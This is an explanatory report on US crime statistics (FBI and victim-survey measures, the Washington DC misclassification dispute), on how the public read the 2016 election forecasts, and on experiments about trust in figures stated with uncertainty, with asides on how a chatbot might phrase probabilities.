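Unlike the 73 immigration teams, people who argue about whether American crime is rising often start from different data, because the federal government measures crime in two ways that can move in opposite directions.

### Police reports and the victim survey

The FBI's violent-crime total counts the murders, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults that police departments record. An aggravated assault is a serious attack, usually one that involves a weapon or causes severe injury. The total leaves out unreported crimes and depends on how each department classifies the rest.

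The Bureau of Justice Statistics runs the other measure, the National Crime Victimization Survey. Interviewers ask people aged 12 or over in a sample of households about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. The survey can't count murders, because it relies on interviews with victims, but it does count simple assaults, which the FBI's total omits. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives a rate of 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, more than six times the FBI's rate for the same year. Victims reported fewer than half of these to the police, 11.2 per 1,000 (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2025).

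A change in how often victims call the police can therefore make the two measures diverge. Suppose a city has 1,000 assaults one year and half the victims report them, so the police record 500. The next year there are 1,200 assaults, but only 40% of victims report them, so the police record 480. Assaults have risen by 20%, but the police figure has fallen by 4%.

The national measures diverged in this way in 2022. The FBI first reported that violent crime had fallen by about 2%, while the survey's rate rose by 42%, from 16.5 to 23.5 victimizations per 1,000 people. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, warns that the survey's small sample and low response rate make it hard to draw conclusions about trends. The problem with the FBI's figure was the year it used for comparison.

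### The 2021 gap and the disputed revision

For decades, the FBI let police departments submit monthly totals that counted only the most serious offense in each incident. In 2021 it switched to the National Incident-Based Reporting System, which records up to ten offenses per incident, along with details such as weapons and victims. Many departments weren't ready, and nearly 40% of agencies, including the police in New York and Los Angeles, sent no data for 2021. Police in Washington, D.C., didn't switch until August 1 of that year, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026).

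The FBI fills such gaps with estimates, roughly by assuming that a missing agency had the same crime rate as similar agencies that reported. This works well enough for a few small towns but less well for New York, because no other American city is much like it. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) states in a footnote that the 2021 estimates are "below a statistically acceptable level to be nationally representative" and not comparable with other years.

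The FBI resumed accepting the old format alongside the new one, and coverage recovered. For 2025, it received data from 17,075 agencies covering 96.2% of the population in participating areas, including a full year of data from every city police force serving a million people or more. The FBI's current rates per 100,000 people are as follows.

| Year | Murder | All violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.6 | 389.2 |
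| 2021 (unreliable) | 6.5 | 370.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 389.5 |
| 2023 | 6.0 | 381.6 |
| 2024 | 5.1 | 362.9 |
| 2025 | 4.1 | 327.6 |

The violent-crime rate in this table rises by 5% in 2022, although the FBI had first reported a fall. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the FBI released revised figures that implied a rise of about 4.5%, and supporters of Donald Trump accused it of hiding the increase. Trump had already said in a televised debate that the FBI's figures left out the worst cities, which was a fair complaint about 2021 but not about later years.

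Both the fall and the rise depend on the 2021 estimate, which the FBI no longer considers usable. The figures for 2020 and 2022 are almost the same, at 389.2 and 389.5. If a chatbot had been asked in October 2024 whether violent crime rose in 2022, its best answer would have been that nobody had measured the one-year change well, and that police had recorded about as much violence in 2022 as in 2020.

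Revisions also affect the newest figures. In *There Were 14,000 Murders In The United States Last Year*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) expects the FBI to revise its 2025 murder count upwards in summer 2027, and calls that the real test of his own estimate. The FBI reports that the number of violent crimes fell by 9.3% in 2025. If it later raised its 2025 count of violent crimes by 1% and left the 2024 count unchanged, the fall would be 8.4%.

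### Counts that come out sooner

The FBI published its 2025 figures in August 2026, so anyone asked about 2025 crime before then had to use other sources. One such source, Asher's Real-Time Crime Index, collects monthly data directly from police departments. *Reported Crime May Be Falling At A Historic Rate In The US* (Asher, 2025) describes a sample of more than 550 agencies covering nearly 115 million people, about a third of the US population.

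The index's record on murder is good. It showed a fall of 14.4% for 2024, and the FBI later reported nearly 15% (Asher, *Murder Officially Plunged in 2024*). For 2025 it showed a fall of nearly 20% through October (Axios, *U.S. murders on pace for largest one-year drop on record*, 2025), and the FBI's full-year figure was 18.1%. Before the FBI's first release for 2025, Asher estimated that there had been about 14,000 murders that year and said he would count 13,800 or 14,350 as a success. He later calculated that the release implied between 14,073 and 14,110 (Asher, *Figuring Out Last Year's Crime Counts with Help From Rent*, 2026).

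The match between the index and the FBI's figures shows that a sample can be used to estimate the national total. Both get their numbers from the same departments, so their agreement can't confirm that police recorded crimes correctly.

The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank that publishes crime trends for a few dozen cities, compares its counts with the FBI's and drops an offense from a city's data when the two differ by 25%. Council researcher Ernesto Lopez told FactCheck.org that the council's latest report covered 42 cities but used aggravated-assault figures from only 23 (*Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data*, 2025). The council's figures therefore agree with the FBI's partly because it excludes those that don't. The 19 cities whose assault figures were excluded are more informative, because they show how much two counts of assault from the same police force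 can differ.

All the sources show that crime kept falling in 2026, but at different rates. The FBI's preliminary figures for January to June show murder down 23.0% and violent crime down 10.6% from a year earlier. Over the same six months, homicide fell by an average of 18% in the 30 cities with data in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026). Asher's index showed murder down 18.7% and violent crime down 6.4% for January to April, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (2026). The periods and places differ, but a careful estimate of the fall in murder in the first half of 2026 would be closer to 20% than to the FBI's preliminary 23%.

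FBI director Kash Patel attributes the 2025 figures to work by the bureau and local police. The table can't support that causal claim. The murder rate had been falling since 2023, before Patel took the job.

### The dispute over Washington, DC

On August 11, 2025, Trump declared a "crime emergency" in Washington, took control of the city's police and announced that he would send in the National Guard. He claimed that violent crime there was getting worse and that the police were "giving us phony crime stats". Their figures showed homicides down 32% and violent crime down 35% in 2024.

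The second claim had some support from inside the department. The police had suspended a district commander, Michael Pulliam, over changes to crime data, which he denied making improperly. The head of the police union said that supervisors routinely came to crime scenes and told officers to record a lesser offense. Asher told FactCheck.org that the murder figures were "very reliable", because they matched the FBI's and followed the same trend as the Gun Violence Archive and the city health department's data on firearm injuries. But he thought the police website was undercounting other crimes and so probably overstated the fall. The department's reports to the FBI didn't seem to have this problem.

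The website lists only nine kinds of serious crime, so an officer can keep a crime off it by choosing a label that isn't listed. In *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, one commander describes a shooting in which nobody was hit. He had called it an assault with a dangerous weapon, which is one of the nine, but a superior told him that it was "endangerment with a firearm", which isn't listed.

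Five days later the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff published a reply based on the same interviews, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). According to the reply, all eight commanders testified that crime had really fallen since 2023. The commander who had described the shooting was among them, and said, "I've lived that. I've experienced that."

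Later inquiries found a good deal of misclassification:

- US Attorney Jeanine Pirro's office reviewed almost 6,000 reports and concluded that police had misclassified "a significant number", making crime look lower than it was, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*.
- A 554-page internal police investigation found that officials had downgraded hundreds of crimes. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one captain changed 360 theft reports to "taking property without right". A lieutenant told the investigators that downgrading explained the whole of one district's fall in crime.
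- The inspector general found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in how the department checked its crime reports from 2015 to 2025. It had closed its independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it.

None of these inquiries into D.C. police crime reporting showed that crime had risen. The inspector general didn't test whether past figures were accurate, and many of the known changes involved thefts, which don't count as violent crime. The Democrats' report cites a leaked draft from Pirro's office that identified only ten aggravated assaults that officers should have recorded as assaults with a dangerous weapon. According to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, the internal investigation blamed Chief Pamela Smith's treatment of her commanders but did not find that she had ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Pirro brought no charges, though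 13 officers faced dismissal.

Trump was wrong that crime in Washington was rising and partly right that police had doctored the figures. A chatbot that gave a single probability for "Trump was right about crime in Washington" would be combining two claims with very different evidence.

The 2026 figures make the question harder to answer. By mid-August, police had recorded 768 assaults with a dangerous weapon, up from 548 a year earlier, while homicides had fallen by a third, according to Axios (2026). In the spring, officers had taken a course on classifying crimes. Some of the 40% rise in assaults may therefore be crimes that police would have recorded as less serious offenses in 2025, but nobody knows how much.

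### Widening a range for missing data

When some places don't report, the national change depends on what happened there. If places with a share *s* of last year's crime do report, and crime changed by *a* in those places and by *b* in the others, then

$$\text{national change} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose *s* is 65%, roughly as in 2021, and crime fell by 2% where police reported. A rise of only 3.7% in the places where police did not report would cancel the fall. For 2025, *s* is about 96%, using population as a stand-in for crime. Murder fell by about 18%, so murders in the non-reporting places would have had to rise to more than five times their previous number to cancel the fall.

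The same formula shows how much to widen a range. If the missing places could plausibly differ from the others by ten percentage points either way, the national range should grow by 3.5 points on each side when 35% of crime is missing, and by 0.4 points when 4% is missing. The range can be narrower if there is a record of past errors. For example, Asher's index leaves out two-thirds of the population, so the formula would add almost seven points on each side, but the index's last two annual murder figures were each within two points of the FBI's.

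This allows for reports that never arrived. It does nothing about reports that are wrong, which need a separate allowance.

### Three claims and their credences

**The probability that fewer people were murdered in the United States in 2025 than in 2024 is above 99%.** A murder leaves a body, and a doctor or coroner records the death separately from the police. The count doesn't depend on victims reporting the crime, and police can't easily reclassify a murder as a minor offense. For the claim to be false, more than 3,000 killings would have to be missing from the 2025 count. Death certificates and the Gun Violence Archive had also confirmed the fall in murders in 2024, so there is little reason to think the police figures had become inaccurate.

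**The probability that Americans suffered fewer violent crimes in 2025 than in 2024, including unreported ones, is about 90%.** The FBI reported a 9.3% fall, with declines in cities of every size, suburbs and rural counties. For crimes recorded by police alone, the probability would be about 98%. But victims reported only 48% of violent crimes in 2024, and if that share fell below 44% in 2025, the police figures could have dropped this much without any fall in violence. That possibility is worth taking seriously because police figures and the national victim survey moved in different directions in 2022.

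The credence depends heavily on the starting year. It should be closer to 60% for a fall between 2020 and 2025. The FBI's rate fell by 16% over those years, but the survey's rate was 42% higher in 2024 than in 2020. Some of that rise may have come from people resuming normal contact with strangers after the pandemic.

**The probability that violent crime in Washington really fell between 2023 and 2025 is about 97%.** The D.C. Criminal Justice Coordinating Council counts 5,336 reported violent crimes in 2023 and 2,473 in 2025, a fall of 54%. Misclassification could account for the whole fall only if the police had hidden nearly 2,900 more violent crimes in 2025 than in 2023. Hiding the same share of crimes every year would not change the trend. Homicides, the hardest crime to hide, also fell by 54% over the two years, with a 32% fall in 2024 and another 32% in 2025, the latter according to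 FOX 5 DC's *End-of-year crime data released for DC* (2026).

The size of the fall is much less certain. The 2026 jump in assaults gives a rough idea of the error. If better classification explains the whole jump, the police missed about 350 assaults in 2025, and violent crime really fell by 47%, assuming they missed none in 2023. If assaults were really falling by 10% in 2026, the police had missed about 490, and violent crime fell by 44%. They may have downgraded robberies too, so a reasonable range is 30% to 50%, with perhaps a 15% chance that the full 54% is real. Outside reviewers could narrow that range by reclassifying a random sample of police reports from 2023 and 2025.

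## How the public read the 2016 election forecasts

A well-founded probability is of little use if readers misunderstand it. Some of the best evidence on how people read probabilities comes from the 2016 US presidential election, which Hillary Clinton lost after forecasters had told the public for months that she would probably beat Donald Trump.

### One lead, many probabilities

The final forecasts gave Clinton between a 71% and a 99% chance of winning. The Independent reported FiveThirtyEight's last figure, while The New York Times (2016) and HuffPost's *HUFFPOLLSTER* (2016) published their own. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) lists the rest. The last column shows how strongly Trump's victory favors FiveThirtyEight's forecast over the forecast in each row.

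| Forecaster | Clinton's chance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71.4% | 1 |
| The New York Times | 85% | 1.9 |
| PredictWise | 89% | 2.6 |
| Kremp / Slate | 90% | 2.9 |
| Daily Kos | 92% | 3.6 |
| HuffPost | 98.2% | 16 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 29 |

Events with a 29% chance happen more than a quarter of the time, so Trump's win is consistent with FiveThirtyEight's forecast of a 71% chance for Clinton. It doesn't prove that forecast right, since a forecaster who had said 50% would have done better, but it is strong evidence against Princeton's 99%. Someone who had found the FiveThirtyEight and Princeton models equally credible before the election should afterwards have put 97% on FiveThirtyEight's. Someone evenly split between FiveThirtyEight and The New York Times should have moved only to 66%.

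The forecasters largely agreed about who was ahead. According to Votamatic (2016), an election-analysis site, the poll-based models shared a best guess of 323 electoral votes for Clinton. The forecasters differed over how wrong the polls could be, and especially over whether the polls could miss in the same direction in many states at once.

Two days before the vote, the neuroscientist Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton forecast, explained how much Clinton's estimated chance of winning depended on the polls' likely error. *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* (Wang, 2016) put her 2.6 points ahead, meaning that every poll would have to shift by 2.6 points to make the race a toss-up. Wang divided that lead by the likely error and converted the result to a probability using a bell curve with fatter tails than usual (a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom). He called choosing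 the error "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". By my calculation, his method gives Clinton a 98% chance if the likely error is 0.8 points, 95% if it is 1.1, 86% if 2 and 68% if 5.

He came to think that 1.1 points was more reasonable than his original assumption, but wouldn't change the site's calculation so late. His election-day post, *Final Projections 2016*, gave 93% on the revised assumption. With that figure, the likelihood ratio in the table's last row falls from 29 to 4.

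Wang also called more states correctly than FiveThirtyEight, 46 to 45. But BuzzFeed News found that FiveThirtyEight had the best Brier scores across the states. HuffPost and Daily Kos had the worst because they had treated Clinton as nearly certain to win Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan.

### Mistaking a chance for a share of the vote

Wang ate a bug on CNN after the election. In an article that Hot Air reposted as *Why I had to eat a bug on CNN* (2016), he asked whether forecasters had lulled voters into complacency. He thought reporting a lead of 2.2 points, give or take several, would have conveyed the uncertainty better than a probability.

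Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, compared the two ways of presenting a race. They described an imaginary Senate election to 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel and asked them to picture a candidate who shared most of their views. Some respondents read the candidate's expected share of the vote, between 45% and 55%. Others read the chance of winning, between 13% and 87%, and a third group read both. Everyone then estimated the vote share and the likelihood of victory. These are the averages at the top of the range:

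| Respondents read | Estimated vote share | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of winning" | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read the probability expected a landslide. Averaged over all the races, they were also about 7 percentage points more certain of who would win.

Part of the explanation is that some people mistook the probability for a share of the vote. Of those who saw only the probability, 8.6% estimated a vote share within a point of it. Of those who saw only the vote share, just 0.6% gave the matching probability as their estimate of the share. Showing people both numbers reduced the confusion to 2.1%. Westwood and colleagues also stress that 38% of all respondents gave the same number for vote share and likelihood of winning. That figure overstates the confusion, because nearly half of those respondents answered 50% to both,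 which is reasonable in a close race.

FiveThirtyEight's podcast hosts objected that the experiment shows people being too cautious, since they read an 87% chance as 70%. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, Messing concedes that probabilities convey who will win slightly better than vote shares do. He replies that the paper's headline is about confusion, not accuracy, and that people can be confused and still end up closer to the right answer. I think the hosts have the stronger argument when readers only want to know who will win. Readers shown the vote share underestimated the chance of winning by 27 points, compared with 17 for readers shown the probability.

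The hosts also asked how 55% of the vote, with a margin of error of 2 points, could mean an 87% chance of winning. The code that Messing published in reply shows that it doesn't. He imagined 20 polls whose results vary with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The 2-point margin of error describes the average of the 20 polls, which varies much less than a single poll, but he calculated the 87% from the full 4.5 points. That chance fits a margin of error of about 9 points, and a candidate whose 55% was accurate to within 2 points would be virtually certain to win.

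This flaw matters less than it might have, because showing people the margin of error did not change their answers. The finding that people misread the forecast as a landslide also holds despite the flaw. An expected vote share of 64.6% would fit an 87% chance of winning only if forecasts were typically off by about 13 points, and polls are far more accurate than that.

Other experiments found the same pattern. Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, compared forecasts stated as chances with forecasts stated as expected margins in five studies. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* describes one in which some people saw that the Golden State Warriors had an 84% chance of winning a basketball game, and others saw that they were expected to win by 10 points. The first group overestimated the margin and bet more money than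 the second, which underestimated the chance of winning.

### A voting game with money at stake

If a probability makes a race look settled, some people may not bother to vote. In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned each person to one of two teams for five rounds. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both of which the researchers set at random.

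Voting fell as the probability moved away from 50%. Compared with even odds, voting was 3.4 percentage points lower when a team had a 70% chance of winning and 6.9 points lower when it had a 90% chance. Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect. Because every player saw both numbers, the game shows which one they responded to, but not how many would have voted if they had seen only a vote share.

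The players didn't behave as if they were calculating their expected winnings. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so paying $1 to vote made sense only for someone with more than a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote. Many paid anyway, and telling them that the group was larger didn't change their behavior. They seem to have judged only roughly whether their vote might matter. Real voters may do the same, but habit, a sense of duty and campaigns knocking on their doors also affect whether they vote.

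The statistician Andrew Gelman accepts that forecasts stated as probabilities make people expect lopsided results, but he is less sure that they affect turnout. So many things influence whether someone votes that he finds it hard to see how one number could matter much, though even a small effect could decide a close election. Oleg Urminsky adds that the format changes people's beliefs least when a race is close. His own studies found no significant effect on voting intentions.

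The paper answers that stated intentions to vote are a poor test. In its first experiment, 93% of respondents said they would vote whatever they had read, which leaves little room for any difference to appear. It also cites real elections in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. But an exit poll is a much stronger signal than a forecast, since it reports how others have already voted.

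The forecasts could have hurt Clinton only if they kept more of her supporters than Trump's at home. In Westwood and colleagues' game, forecasts affected turnout about equally for leading and trailing teams. The researchers therefore rely on evidence that the forecasting sites had left-leaning audiences to argue for a difference between the two candidates' supporters.

Invented figures can illustrate how large the effect could have been. If forecasts had reached 10% of Clinton's likely voters and 5% of Trump's in an evenly split state, and 7% of those people had stayed home, Clinton would have lost about 0.17 percentage points relative to Trump. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Doubling the audience would have flipped Michigan, but winning Michigan alone would not have made her president. Messing says the work can't establish whether forecasts were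 decisive.

### Dots, intervals and falling balls

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Swaying the Public*, studied forecasts of real elections while people were waiting for the results. They built a forecasting website for the 2022 races for governor and recruited 1,327 people in 15 states. Each participant who returned saw one of four displays:

- a dot plot, with 100 dots for 100 possible results
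- two dot plots, one for each candidate
- two shaded intervals, one for each candidate's share of the vote
- an animation in which balls bounce through pegs, as in the television game Plinko, and pile up at possible results

Participants trusted the forecast they saw more than they had trusted election forecasts in general. On a seven-point scale, the increase was 0.50 points when the forecast favored a Democrat and 0.82 points when it favored a Republican. Some of this increase may reflect the switch from judging all forecasts to judging one, and there was no comparison group without a forecast. Negative feelings fell when the forecast favored a Democrat but hardly changed when it favored a Republican.

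When a forecast favored their own party, Republicans felt better about it and trusted it more than Democrats did. Democrats felt worse than Republicans did when the other party was ahead. The single dot plot widened these gaps. The pair of dot plots seemed to narrow them, but people also found that display the most confusing, so they may have taken less from it.

Participants reported their voting intentions only after seeing a forecast, so the study can compare displays but can't show whether forecasts raise or lower turnout. When a Republican was ahead, voting intentions were 0.78 points higher with the intervals than with the single dot plot. Many participants wrote that they would vote regardless.

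People judged the forecasts largely by whether they agreed with them. The most common reason for trusting a forecast was that it fitted what the person already believed before the election, and that it had matched the result afterwards. In Nevada, the one state where the favorite lost, trust was an estimated 0.28 points lower than it would have been after a correct forecast.

Dot plots help people read probabilities. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes an experiment in which people estimated probabilities more accurately from dots than from a smooth curve. But the dots need labels, because 12 of the 13 people whom Yang, Cai and colleagues interviewed before finishing their displays mistook elements such as dots for votes, districts or polls. The finished displays explained that each dot was one election outcome and that "out of 100 possible election outcomes, Kemp wins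 73". This wording may help too, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

Chatbots usually answer in words, but the 2022 study left out text. The researchers had seen earlier work in which people judged probabilities less accurately from text than from pictures. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) did include text. According to Northwestern University's *Building Informative and Trustworthy Election Forecasts* (2024), participants went through ten simulated elections, with eight correct forecasts and two incorrect ones. Text and dot plots were among the most reliable displays for keeping people's trust. Both findings can be true, because people can trust a sentence they have slightly misread.

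### What forecasters changed

For 2020, Wang assumed a polling error of at least two points. He wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium's site that the same minimum would have given Clinton a 68% chance in 2016, "which seems about right". That figure seems too low by his own method. He recalled her final lead as 1.1 points, but his election-day post gave it as 2.2, and 1.1 was the error he had assumed in 2016. With a lead of 2.2 points and an error of 2, his formula gives about 82%.

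For 2024 the site's header showed Kamala Harris with 265 electoral votes, a range of 239 to 292, and the race 0.3 points from a toss-up, but no probability of winning. Betting markets leaned towards Trump, but the main statistical models put the race near 50%, where mistaking a chance of winning for a vote share does little harm.

For Germany's 2021 election, The Economist had already tried showing ranges without single best estimates or chances of winning, a display Jessica Hullman praised in *Forecast displays that emphasize uncertainty* (2021). *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020) had warned that readers come for the probability and may try to work it out themselves if it is missing. The Senate experiment suggests their estimates would be poor, since people who saw a 55% vote share thought the race was close to even.

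Newsrooms still differ in how they show uncertainty. In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), journalists describe showing a range instead of an exact percentage for polls, but some leave ranges off charts with many parties because the bands overlap. *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of partial vote counts during the 2024 election. The display slightly reduced belief in evidence of fraud, but interviews showed tension over how useful live forecasts were.

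### A percentage in a chatbot's sentence

A chatbot that says "Clinton has a 71% chance" should expect some readers to hear that she will get 71% of the vote, and many others to treat the race as closer than 71% implies. Giving both numbers reduces the mix-up, though in the Senate experiment it also pulled people's estimates of the chance further towards 50%. Different units might keep the numbers apart:

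> Clinton will probably win. She leads by about 2 points in the states that matter most, but polls can miss by that much. Trump would win about 3 times in 10.

Stating Trump's chance also helps keep readers from deciding that the forecast was wrong just because he won. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* reports seven experiments in which people judged the same prediction differently depending on which outcome's probability the forecaster had stated. Once Trump has won, "a 71% chance for Clinton" looks wrong, while "a 29% chance for Trump" looks more like a warning that he could win.

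On questions such as the origin of COVID-19, readers could confuse a probability with a share of experts, as they could confuse it with a vote share in an election forecast. A reader told there is a 25% chance that the virus leaked from a laboratory could easily think that 25% of scientists believe it did. The election studies didn't test that misreading. Until someone does, a chatbot could add a few words to prevent it: "about a 1 in 4 chance, which is my estimate from the evidence and not the share of scientists who think so".

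## Trust in figures that come with a stated uncertainty

Readers of election forecasts can mistake a chance of winning for a share of the vote. Even readers who understand a probability may think less of the person who states it. Scientists and officials often leave uncertainty out of public statements for fear of looking incompetent. Researchers have tested many times whether this fear is justified, but mostly with statistics such as the unemployment rate and rarely with politically disputed claims.

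### Five experiments on published figures

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third saw the estimate with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty around it and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

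On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop to 4.31 was not statistically significant. The range left trust in the report's writers unchanged, while the sentence lowered it from 4.55 to 4.19.

The table gives the combined effects from the first four experiments, in standard deviations.

| Compared with no stated uncertainty | Range | Sentence |
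|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

A drop of 0.15 means that a typical person who saw the range trusted the number more than about 44% of those who saw no uncertainty did. With no effect, this would be 50%. A typical person who saw the sentence trusted the number more than about 29% of those who saw no uncertainty did.

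This doesn't show that numbers are generally better than words. The sentence didn't indicate how far off the estimate might be, so its readers had less information than those who saw the range. A word such as "likely" might do less harm, because it at least suggests a probability.

Small differences in format also mattered. The third experiment used a news story in which unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust in the number. Adding "±99,000", which means the same thing, did reduce it, as did giving the range without the 116,000. Writing "an estimated 116,000" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

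The fourth experiment tested a politically divisive figure on 1,050 people, chosen to match the UK population by age, sex and region. They all read that 101,000 more people had moved to the UK from the EU in 2017 than had left, and some also saw a range of 68,000 to 132,000. The range again had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the civil servants responsible for it. People who favored immigration trusted both more than people who opposed it did, but the two groups reacted to the range in the same way. The researchers did not compare people by political party.

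For the last experiment, BBC News showed visitors to its website different versions of a real article about unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered a survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain (0.19 standard deviations) but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers had chosen to take part, and about three-quarters of them had a university degree.

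Ranges may do so little harm to trust partly because readers hardly use them. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and this made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. Readers who trust an estimate just as much when it could be off by 10% as when it could be off by 2% haven't understood how uncertain it is.

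### COVID-19 figures in twelve countries

Because unemployment figures rarely frighten people, the same research group repeated the test early in the pandemic with a figure about COVID-19. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A sentence that mentioned uncertainty without quantifying it lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. The results were similar across countries, except that the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

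A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, compared a current figure with a forecast. Some participants read that about 555 people a day had died in the past week (range 439 to 698), and others that about 591 a day would die in the coming week (range 371 to 1,081). Neither range reduced trust, but this is weak reassurance because neither made the figure seem more uncertain. A preprint of the same paper (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) also describes a pre-pandemic study of 2,250 people, in which ranges again had little effect on trust.

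Other researchers have found larger drops in trust. Kerr and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kreps and Kriner, in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing COVID-19 deaths forecast as a wide range instead of a single number. However, a systematic review published the same year, by Gustafson and Rice, found no experiment in which statistical uncertainty had reduced the credibility of a claim or its source.

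An average effect near zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* notes that many studies find no effect on trust, but that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest and, to some people, less competent. In one study it cites, 66% of participants thought a source was more honest for discussing the uncertainty in its numbers.

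The benefit of stating uncertainty may come later, when a figure changes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines. Participants lost trust in a government representative when they learned that a vaccine worked less well than the representative had first said, but those who had heard from the start that the figure was uncertain lost less trust. There is a similar reason for a chatbot to state uncertainty early if its estimates are likely to change.

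### A range is not a credence

A range around a measured figure is different from a probability assigned to a disputed claim. The migration range means that the true number is probably between 68,000 and 132,000. Neither camp has much reason to object, because the truth could just as easily be above the estimate as below it. But a 25% chance that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory implies that one camp is probably wrong. Some people also reject figures on political or moral grounds, however carefully anyone states them.

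The BBC article shows how a range can imply a probability without stating it. It reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, but the range around the new figure, 3.7% to 4.1%, includes 3.8%, so the rate may not have risen. If this was a 95% range, the standard error was about 0.1 points. If the earlier figure had an independent error of the same size, the standard error of the change was 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14 points. The reported rise was then 0.7 standard errors above zero, so the chance of a real rise was about 76%. The experiment tested how readers reacted to the range, but not how they would have reacted to "there is a 76% chance that unemployment rose", which a government's supporters and opponents might have received very differently.

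The results on ranges are therefore good evidence for answers about the size of an effect, such as how many jobs a minimum wage would eliminate, but weaker evidence for answers about whether a claim is true.

### Advisers who state probabilities

Experiments on advice come closer to testing how people respond to a stated probability. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 people across 11 studies received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They preferred confident advisers to ones who said they were "not sure", but they did not rate advisers lower for giving a numerical probability. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that most participants who had to choose preferred the adviser who included uncertainty. The one exception was that people disliked it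 when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later let people choose between an adviser's estimate and their own. In all but one study, people chose the adviser's at least slightly more often when it came with a confidence interval. Readers may see a range or a percentage as evidence of careful work, while taking "not sure" as a sign of ignorance.

When an event happens after an adviser gave it only a 20% chance, many people think the adviser was wrong. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested this with a story about a volcano. Participants read a volcanologist's forecast that lava would travel 3.5 km, stated as "unlikely", "20% likelihood" or a combination of the two. They rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, then rated the expert again after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km. Ratings fell for every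 format, but least for "20% likelihood" and most for "unlikely". They also fell significantly more for "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than for the number alone.

People seem to hear "unlikely" as "it won't happen". When researchers show people a chart of past outcomes and ask them to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km", they tend to choose a distance greater than any on the chart. They don't do this when the sentence gives a numerical probability.

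Jenkins and colleagues tested only cases where the unlikely event happened. If the lava had stopped short, "unlikely" might have earned the expert more credit than "20%", because it sounds more like a prediction that the lava would stop short. A forecaster who always used words could then regain the lost credit in the four cases out of five where the event doesn't happen.

Participants in these experiments had no political reason to want the volcanologist to be wrong. A better test would give Democrats and Republicans a percentage, a verbal probability or a refusal to answer on a question such as the origin of COVID-19, and measure how much each group trusted the source before and after an answer that went against their views.

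### AI answers that carry a confidence score

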